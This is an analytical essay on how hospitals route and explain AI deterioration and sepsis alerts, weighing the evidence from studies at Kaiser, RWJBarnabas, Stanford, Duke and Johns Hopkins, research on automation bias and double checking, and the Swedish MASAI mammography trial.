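At Kaiser's threshold, the software flags 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate, so the people who receive its alerts can catch at most that share. If the remote nurse, the response nurse and the physician each correctly handled 90% of the flagged patients passed to them, they would catch about 36 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. Ward staff may notice some of the unflagged patients themselves, but Kaiser hides the scores from them, so they can't see when a patient is just below the threshold.

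This limit helps explain why a large effect on flagged patients becomes a small one across a hospital. Only 8% of the hospitalisations in the study reached the threshold, so the estimated fall of 3.8 percentage points in these patients' mortality amounts to about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. About 54 per 1,000 eligible patients died within 30 days of admission.

Kaiser could lower the threshold to flag more patients, but it would also get more false alarms, because a patient who only just reaches the current threshold has about an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Researchers at Barnes-Jewish faced the same trade-off and accepted a sensitivity of about 40% to keep the number of alerts manageable for each ward. In the 2011 trial, each ward got about one and a half alerts a day.

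The software can usefully flag more patients when the person receiving its alerts has more time to read them. A nurse who only screens alerts can read more of them than a charge nurse who is also running a ward. This is a good argument for remote screening, even if remote nurses are no better at judging which patients are in danger.

### Alerts and extra staff

Kaiser's hospitals changed much more than who received the alerts. According to AHRQ, Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time response nurses, which at 40 hours a week is just enough to keep one on duty at all times. These nurses had no regular patients. They visited high-risk patients proactively as well as responding to alerts, so they might have saved some lives without the software. Kaiser also trained staff and made palliative care available seven days a week.

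Escobar and colleagues found no consistent changes in treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause. Among patients who never triggered an alert, mortality hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence against a general improvement in care. But ICU admissions in the same group fell by about 6%, so something other than the response to alerts may have been changing too.

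Kollef's trial avoids this problem because both groups of patients had access to the same response team, and only the alert differed. But the trial was too small for its disappointing result to show that Kaiser's benefit came from the extra nurses. A 16% reduction in deaths, like Kaiser's, is well within the trial's margin of error.

### Bypassing the bedside nurse

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, also decided against sending alerts to bedside nurses or to the attending physicians in charge of patients' care. It wanted to reduce their administrative burden and prevent delays, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The group uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's health-record software. When a patient's score reaches 60, members of the rapid response team get a text message that includes the main reason for the alert, which is brief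 but more explanation than many of these systems provide.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. After adjusting for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. Response teams attended patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to the ICU did not rise significantly.

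The additional visits probably don't account for all of the improvement. An 18% cut in the odds would bring 23.1% down to about 19.8%, or roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. About 12 more stays per 100 included a visit. If those extra visits were the only cause, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have helped, as may the staff training and electronic record alerts that came with the system.

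The hospitals also reorganised the response teams. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical and quality officer and a co-author of the study, says in Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project showed that a full team needs to be available at all hours. Another senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". This is a reasonable reading of the study, but a before-and-after comparison of patients can't establish which part of the partnership mattered.

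Anderson also told Southwick that the doctor and the nurse make the final decision. RWJBarnabas therefore leaves formal authority with people it has chosen not to alert directly. It relies on the response team to reach them, which the team can do only if it is properly staffed.

Escobar and colleagues measured patient outcomes, but not what bedside nurses thought of remote colleagues reading their patients' charts. They do describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of a standard warning score sent alerts to the ward. Excessive alerts frustrated clinicians, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score. Hospital deaths and ICU admissions did not change. Hospitals can also send fewer alerts without changing who receives them. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, for example, has built a system that, after sending a page about a patient, suppresses further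 pages about that patient for six hours.

### Telling the nurse and the physician together

Stanford Hospital sent its alerts to both the patient's nurse and the physician on the ward. It used the Epic index with a threshold of 65, according to The Hospitalist. The message to the physician, reproduced in a Stanford handout, gave a 1 in 5 chance that the patient would need the ICU or a rapid response team in the next 6 to 18 hours. It also included a request to meet with the nurse. After the meeting, the nurse recorded who had attended and what they had decided. The staff had to work out the likely cause of the deterioration themselves, and the physician's team recorded it.

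The 1 in 5 figure came from testing the model on earlier patients. In Armitage (2024), *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*, a member of the Stanford team describes that accuracy as good enough to justify a conversation. A false alarm that leads to a short meeting between two people is much less harmful than one that leads to unnecessary treatment.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) evaluated the system by comparing patients whose scores were just above the threshold with similar patients whose scores were just below it. Both groups were on the same wards with the same staff, so extra nurses can't explain a difference between them. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, an ICU transfer or treatment for cardiac arrest. The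 study covered 9,938 patients, but Inside Precision Medicine reports that only 963 were in the main analysis.

Rapid response calls are hard to interpret as part of that measure. At RWJBarnabas, the system was supposed to work partly by increasing visits from the response team. At Stanford, a nurse and physician who have just discussed a patient may have less need to call the team, even if the patient is as ill as before. Gallo's result is therefore stronger evidence that the joint alert changed what staff did than that it stopped patients from deteriorating. The comparison also doesn't show whether alerting two people worked better than alerting one.

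### Showing the score to the whole team

Bedside nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check the patient more often and write more in the record, sometimes before the vital signs have changed much. The CONCERN system's model uses these patterns to predict deterioration, and the system displays a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Every nurse, physician and other prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon and double-click it for details of the prediction.

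Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* points out that nurses' concerns may be recorded without leading to immediate action. CONCERN makes those concerns visible to the physicians who can order treatment. The bedside nurse is therefore both a source and a recipient of the warning, whereas Kaiser and RWJBarnabas send their warnings to someone else first.

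Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the display across 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units at four hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). They randomly chose half of the units to show the icon and left the hospitals' rules for responding to deterioration unchanged in all of them. After adjustment, patients' risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in units with the icon. The unadjusted death rates were 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

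This is the most encouraging randomised result for any of these systems, and a change in staffing probably doesn't explain it. But the unadjusted rates overstate the difference, because 12 of the 37 units without the icon were ICUs, compared with 9 of the 37 with it. The adjusted estimate accounts for time in the ICU.

How Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths is a greater concern. They counted a death only if it was the first bad event of the patient's stay, so they would not have counted a patient who made an unplanned move to the ICU and later died there. Such moves were about 25% more likely with the icon, so the analysis may have missed some deaths in that group. Alternatively, the earlier moves may have saved patients who would otherwise have died on the ward. Comparing all deaths in the two groups, whatever had happened first, would help settle this.

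### The randomised trials taken together

In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined randomised trials in a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments even if no trial has tested them against each other. They found that no kind of monitoring technology clearly reduced deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval of 0.61 to 2.31. They rated their confidence in the estimates as very low.

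The finding does not refute the favourable studies. Its interval includes reductions as large as those reported by Kaiser and CONCERN, as well as a doubling of the odds of death. The Kaiser, RWJBarnabas and Stanford studies weren't eligible because they were not randomised trials. CONCERN was eligible, but Yin and colleagues left it out of their main estimate and considered it separately because it mixed ordinary wards with ICUs.

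The main estimate for predictive models therefore rests on only two trials, Kollef's and CoMET. CoMET tested displays of patients' changing risk, and Yin and colleagues judged it to be at high risk of bias. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display, apparently because they thought it was useful. The researchers had to stop following patients for the analysis when they changed beds, which made it harder to find out whether the display helped.

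Yin and colleagues also grouped the trials by type of technology, not by who received the alert. They argue that the same algorithm can have different effects depending on how a hospital delivers the warning and responds to it. An accurate prediction may not help if nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it, or if staff have already recognised the problem. These problems could plausibly explain the two results at Barnes-Jewish, where charge nurses may not have made the calls in 2011 and ward staff were already calling the response team often by 2013.

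None of these studies randomly assigned the same alert to different recipients. The Barnes-Jewish trials come closest, but they took place two years apart, and the hospital made the response nurse's job a dedicated post in the meantime. A direct test would keep the score, threshold and staffing the same and vary only who receives the alert.

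## Sepsis alerts with and without reasons

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has no single agreed definition. Specialists reviewing the same patient's records often disagree about whether the patient has it. Early antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths, so many US hospitals use software to look for sepsis.

At Johns Hopkins's hospitals, the treating clinician can see why the sepsis software flagged a patient. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the software gives no reasons, and a nurse phones the doctor. A third system, from the health-records company Epic, shows how hard it is to make any arrangement work when most alerts are false. The systems also differ in accuracy and staffing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

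### Duke's nurse and the telephone call

Duke launched its system, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department in November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The paper is an insiders' account by people who helped build and evaluate the system, although they include Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone".

A deep-learning model estimates each adult patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for it. A tablet shows patients with a risk score above 60% as red cards and those who meet the criteria as black cards. A rapid response nurse carries the tablet for a 12-hour shift, alongside other duties around the hospital, and phones the emergency physician about every red or black card. The physician never sees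 the tablet, but only the physician can decide that the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse then tracks whether staff complete the recommended tests and treatments over the next six hours.

The risk score's positive predictive value at the 60% threshold was 20%, so one in five red cards concerned a real case. The share was higher across all calls, because the black cards concerned patients who already met the criteria. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk, in a department with roughly 200 visits a day. The physicians on duty therefore shared five or six false alarms a day. By contrast, an earlier Duke alert had popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of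 the notifications.

The developers made no deliberate effort to explain the model's output. Clinical leaders preferred a higher positive predictive value to an interpretable model, and the recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause of the sepsis. Duke's clinicians also believed that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses, and explaining a patient's high score would not have reminded staff to take a blood culture. Before the launch, only 51% of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis had received antibiotics, a blood culture and a test for lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) within three hours.

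### What stood in for explanations

Duke gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on prescription drug labels. It covers the model's accuracy, the patients it suits and the settings where staff should not use it, such as intensive care. It also warns that the model gives no rationale for high scores.

The team trained the model on Duke's own patients and ran it silently for three months before the launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. A safety board oversaw the project. Sendak and colleagues call the board external, although it included the chief nursing officer. The clinicians set targets in advance and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

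A physician can use these measures to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not to tell which of five red cards is the real case. The nurses helped with that by opening each patient's record before they phoned, so that they could answer the physician's questions. The designers had not planned this. Over time the nurses became expert at judging sepsis remotely. The physician therefore received reasons to suspect sepsis in a particular patient, much as Kaiser's response nurses did from their remote colleagues, but not reasons for the model's score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs don't, and that connecting outputs to decisions takes considerable work.

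A weakness of this arrangement is that the nurse may phone a physician to report a high score that partly reflects the physician's own suspicion. The model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, which physicians often order because they already suspect sepsis. A list of the factors behind the score would show the nurse when this happens. Without the list, the nurse can see in the record that someone ordered antibiotics, but not how much the order raised the score.

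### Sepsis Watch's results

There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch helped patients. Sendak and colleagues reported no clinical outcomes in their account of the launch. They planned a before-and-after trial, partly because a small group of trained nurses could hardly use the system for some patients and ignore it for others. Duke University's registry entry lists the trial as completed.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that Duke's federally reported compliance with the three-hour treatment standard has doubled since the launch. Doubling the 51% measured beforehand would exceed 100%, so the two figures must be based on different patients or definitions. *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a promotional document, advertises a 31% reduction in mortality. Such a figure is weak evidence without a sound comparison group. Even the planned trial could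 not separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of staff training, weekly performance reports and a nurse who checks that treatment happens.

The nurse's other duties could also matter. AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) describes how WellSpan Health, a hospital group, first gave its sepsis work to on-site response nurses. Treatment improved and deaths fell, but the gains did not last once the nurses took on other work. WellSpan then sent the alerts to a remote team. Compliance with treatment standards rose from about 50% to 90%, and median monthly mortality among sepsis patients was 5.29%, against an expected 7.75%. The expected rate is a statistical estimate rather than a result from a control group, so the remote team may not have caused the whole difference.

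### TREWS shows its reasons to the treating clinician

Johns Hopkins gives the alert, the reasons and the decision to the same person. Its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, puts an icon beside the patient's name in the clinician's list, without a pop-up or pager message. A clinician who clicks the icon sees the factors behind the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the treatment given so far. The clinician can then confirm that the patient has sepsis or dismiss the alert. A nurse can also screen an alert first and pass it on.

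Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed the system at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. Of its 31,591 alerts, clinicians evaluated 89% at some point and 73% within three hours. In earlier studies of similar tools, users typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Henry and colleagues suggest that displaying the context of each alert may have helped, along with the system's accuracy and its integration into the ordinary health record. Every clinician could see the reasons, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have responded to fewer alerts without the reasons.

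Clinicians can respond to an alert and still miss sepsis. Henry and colleagues used health records to identify 9,805 hospital visits that involved sepsis. TREWS flagged 8,033 of them, a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed 5,388, about 55% of the total. More cases were flagged but not confirmed (2,645) than were never flagged (1,772). Some unconfirmed patients were still treated, as clinicians could start treatment without recording anything in TREWS. Others may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician looked.

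Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms, was younger or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. An early warning could add most for patients without typical symptoms, because a doctor is least likely to suspect sepsis in them unaided. The displayed factors evidently did not persuade clinicians in many of these cases.

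Some clinicians may also have made the opposite error and accepted the software's suggestion too readily. Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only about half of those patients met the study's definition of sepsis. Other clinicians may have been right about patients the definition missed, or may have treated an infection before it damaged any organs. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to measure unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

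### Confirmed alerts and lower mortality

The most widely cited evidence for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that, among the sepsis patients TREWS flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. The researchers adjusted for as many other influences as they could and described the result as an association.

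The groups are hard to compare because clinicians' behaviour decided which patients were in each. Freethink points out that an alert may have gone unanswered because the care team was small or overwhelmed, which could have harmed the patient with or without TREWS. Clinicians who answer alerts quickly may also notice a falling blood pressure quickly.

Henry and colleagues found that clinicians promptly evaluated fewer alerts after a day with many alerts on the unit, and dismissed more alerts about severely ill patients. Both tendencies could make patients with confirmed alerts look better off. The researchers could adjust for recorded severity and the number of alerts, but not fully for how attentive or hard-pressed a particular clinician was.

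A similar problem affects the treatment times. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed than for patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or did not evaluate in time. But confirming an alert means recording a belief that the patient has sepsis, and clinicians who believe that will usually order antibiotics. Some would have reached the same conclusion without the alert. To measure the effect of TREWS, researchers would have to compare patients treated when the system was available with patients treated when it was not, regardless of how clinicians responded to the alerts.

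Some of the evaluators also stood to gain from a good result. Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology, and Saria founded the company. These interests make an independent trial more desirable, though they are no reason to discard the findings.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model after its release in 2018. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations and published the results in 2021. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, to avoid counting cases where the model only picked up on a doctor's suspicions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model ranked patients correctly 63% of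 the time, compared with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. This measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%.

Epic's sepsis model missed most cases and still raised many false alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% among admitted patients at standard thresholds. In response to a later study of the alerts' timing, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold. But, as with Kaiser's alerts, changing the threshold reduces either missed cases or false alarms only by increasing the other.

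In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

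| Second Epic model | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site and threshold. It typically flagged the patients it correctly identified between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the study excluded patients who met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there, compared with 60% of the cases included in the study. Wong and colleagues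 did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

The last two rows of the table differ so much because the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Someone who sees each patient once checks about four to eight flagged patients to find one who will develop sepsis during the stay, while responding to every high score means dealing with more than 20 alerts for each case that develops in the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found the same gap when they tested the version without local adjustment at the Tufts hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospitalisation but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

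Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, and in their simulation, muting them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour muting, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. An early false alarm could mute the later alert that came just before the patient developed sepsis. A list avoids this problem because the patient stays on it without setting off a new alarm. Duke's first version of Sepsis Watch let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the second version removed this feature to keep every patient visible.

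Explanations might make false alerts quicker to dismiss, but they would not make them less frequent. The second Epic model's positive predictive value per patient is close to the 20% that Duke reported for its high-risk alerts, though the two studies may have defined a correct alert differently. Duke's physicians could tolerate that proportion of false alerts because a nurse had already read the record and there were only a few calls a day.

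### Do accurate systems need explanations?

Several philosophers argue that an accurate system needs no explanations. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, summarizes their case before replying to it in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work. If doctors prefer a less accurate system because they can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed or have needless tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor is justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. They consider a process reliable only if experts know its inputs are relevant, so a system that predicted criminality from faces would fail even if it scored well on a test.

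Sendak and colleagues make a similar argument from hospital practice. Doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, because they know how often the tests are right and regulators ensure that the tests are reliable. Doctors could come to trust a sepsis model in the same way.

The comparison with a blood test is a good one, but it sets a demanding standard. The second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to flag the same share of cases. Few doctors would accept a blood test that varied this much unless their own laboratory had checked it. An alert that is wrong four times out of five gives a doctor reason to examine the patient but not to believe that the patient has sepsis.

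Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that a system's accuracy doesn't determine the outcome when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's was different. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

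These experiments show that people use accurate advice badly, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have produced little or no improvement, but argues that these methods don't make systems understandable, since people who see the explanations are no better at predicting what the system will do. Better explanations might therefore work, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task reduced excessive reliance. In another study, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it less when it gave reasons as well as answers. Those who received only answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

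Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. A person who wants to challenge the reasoning behind a decision, and not just the data, has to know that reasoning. Developers who know why a system failed may also be able to fix it more precisely, though Buijsman admits that targeted repairs are still difficult.

He doesn't conclude that hospitals should ban opaque systems. If one leads to better results despite these problems, he accepts that there is no outcome-based case for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. He wants someone to be able to explain the final decision, so he advises against systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, because they leave the person in charge only to agree or disagree.

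Sepsis Watch largely meets this standard. Its alert leads to a conversation about the patient, and the physician can justify treatment from the examination and test results without mentioning the score. TREWS is closer to what Buijsman would avoid, because it shows clinicians a probability of sepsis and then prompts them to judge whether the patient has sepsis. It also shows them the factors behind the alert, which they can check against the patient.

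## Two people checking one machine

Organisations that think one checker may not be enough often add a second. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Two pilots watch the same autopilot, and two nurses may work out the same drug dose. Both people in each pair do the same check, and either can catch the error, whereas Duke's nurse and physician had different jobs.

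A checker who catches 60% of errors misses 40%. A second checker who works independently and just as carefully should catch 60% of what the first one misses, so the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and catches 84%. This calculation assumes that neither person relaxes because the other is there. It also assumes that they don't tend to miss the same errors, which they will if the same misleading explanation convinces both. Suppose 30 of 100 errors come with explanations good enough to fool anyone:

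| Out of 100 errors | Each checker catches | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and careful | 60 | 84 |
| Independent, but both relax | 40 | 64 |
| Careful, but the same 30 errors fool both | 60 | 69 |
| Both relax, and the same 30 errors fool both | 40 | 57 |

In the last row, two people catch fewer errors than one careful person would. Less careful checking alone can cause this, but only if each person catches fewer than about 37% of the errors. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry with AI advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were wrong more than half the time.

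A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions, and one objection is enough to stop a decision, the pair will stop nearly 10% of them.

### A second person in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias for NASA using a simple flight simulator. Her final report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept an aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. The aid missed six events and gave six false instructions. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

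Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while students who had no aid and watched the gauges for everything missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six false instructions. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. But students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to make more errors.

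Skitka then compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, all using the aid, in a study published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If someone working alone misses 1.85 of six events, two equally attentive people working independently should both miss only about 0.6 of the six.

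However, checking was only part of the second person's job. The pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot watched for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work. Real co-pilots have other duties too, but the result is better evidence about a distracted helper than about a person whose only job is to check. In a study published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots. Skitka points out that this study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

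Some participants in the student experiment were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of false instructions participants followed, from 3.8 to 2.6, but not the number of events they missed. A false instruction gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event.

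### Social loafing

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. It is one form of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person makes less effort or is less answerable when several people share a task. Loafing makes an error more likely, whereas the problem of many hands concerns whom to blame afterwards. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when their partner seems good at the job.

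Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, measured how much effort people put into checking. For a 2018 paper subtitled "four eyes don't see more than two, if everyone turns a blind eye", she had people monitor an automated chemical plant alone or in pairs and recorded which automated decisions they cross-checked. Each person in a pair checked fewer decisions on average than a person working alone. Even counting every decision that at least one partner had checked, the pairs did not check significantly more than individuals did.

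The partners in that experiment watched the plant at the same time, but the results are better when one person finishes a check before the other begins. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images resembling mammograms for rare targets. Each of two experiments compared about 20 people working alone with about 40 working in pairs. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People in pairs searched for longer than those working alone, rather than loafing, and found more targets, though they also raised more false alarms.

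In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but still found as many targets, with fewer false alarms. The pairs also outperformed people working alone. The drawback was larger in an earlier study that Cymek describes, where people who saw the results of a nearly perfect colleague checked much less and found fewer defects. Even so, the pairs found more defects than individuals. So a second checker usually adds something, although less than the multiplication implies.

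The first inspector can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but five later defects were unmarked. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

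The two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. They also reported feeling similarly responsible and trying similarly hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot were looking without taking in what they saw. If so, an organisation can't tell whether someone is checking properly by recording how long they spend on each case or which parts of the screen they open. The evidence is thin because the difference between the groups appears to be significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not have made people more careful.

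The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so even a less attentive student who kept its marks and found 3.3 more would finish with about 94. Students working alone still found fewer, about 80% of the defects, or 77. Loafing matters most when the errors the machine misses are unusually harmful, or when the organisation relies on the person to find those errors.

### Making each checker answerable

If people relax because nobody will know who missed the error, making them answer for their own work should help. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Having to answer for other parts of the task did not have the same effect. So an organisation that holds its checkers accountable only for speed shouldn't expect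 them to catch more errors.

In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid only if they were not accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect, though pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already know that they answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

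When two people give one joint answer, it is hard to hold each of them accountable. Recording each person's verdict before combining them would solve part of the problem, but a manager also needs to know which verdicts were wrong. Airports insert fake threat images into baggage scans so that screeners don't grow used to finding nothing. A manager could similarly plant known errors in the machine's output and score each checker on them.

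### One reader or two in the Swedish trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks.

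An interim analysis covered 80,000 women, half of whom had been randomly assigned to standard double reading. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 compared with 83,231) and found more cancers (244 compared with 203). Scans that the AI scored 10 made up 7% of the AI group's total but contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 of these scans, but in only about one in 5,000 of those that scored 1 to 7, so a second reading of the low-scoring scans would have taken a lot of time and found very little.

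The full results, which cover about 106,000 women, appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

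Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, so the figure needs careful interpretation. In the interim analysis, 60 cancers in the AI group had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Some of these might never have become dangerous. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so harmless ones don't explain the whole gain.

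Radiologists kept the final decision on whether to call a woman back for further tests. Lång and colleagues argue that this reduced false positives and met established medical and legal requirements, whereas the law is unclear about AI that reads scans alone. For most scans, one radiologist decided alone. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could do so, and they could refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Lång and colleagues had worried that reading alone would make radiologists anxious and increase the number of these meetings, but the share of scans that led to one did not change.

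The readers' judgements were only partly independent, because readers saw the risk score before they read a scan, and second readers also saw the first reader's verdict. Lång and colleagues wanted to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high-risk. This works well when the score is right, but when a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, expecting to find nothing, and the software marks nothing. Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely on the AI too much if it keeps performing well.

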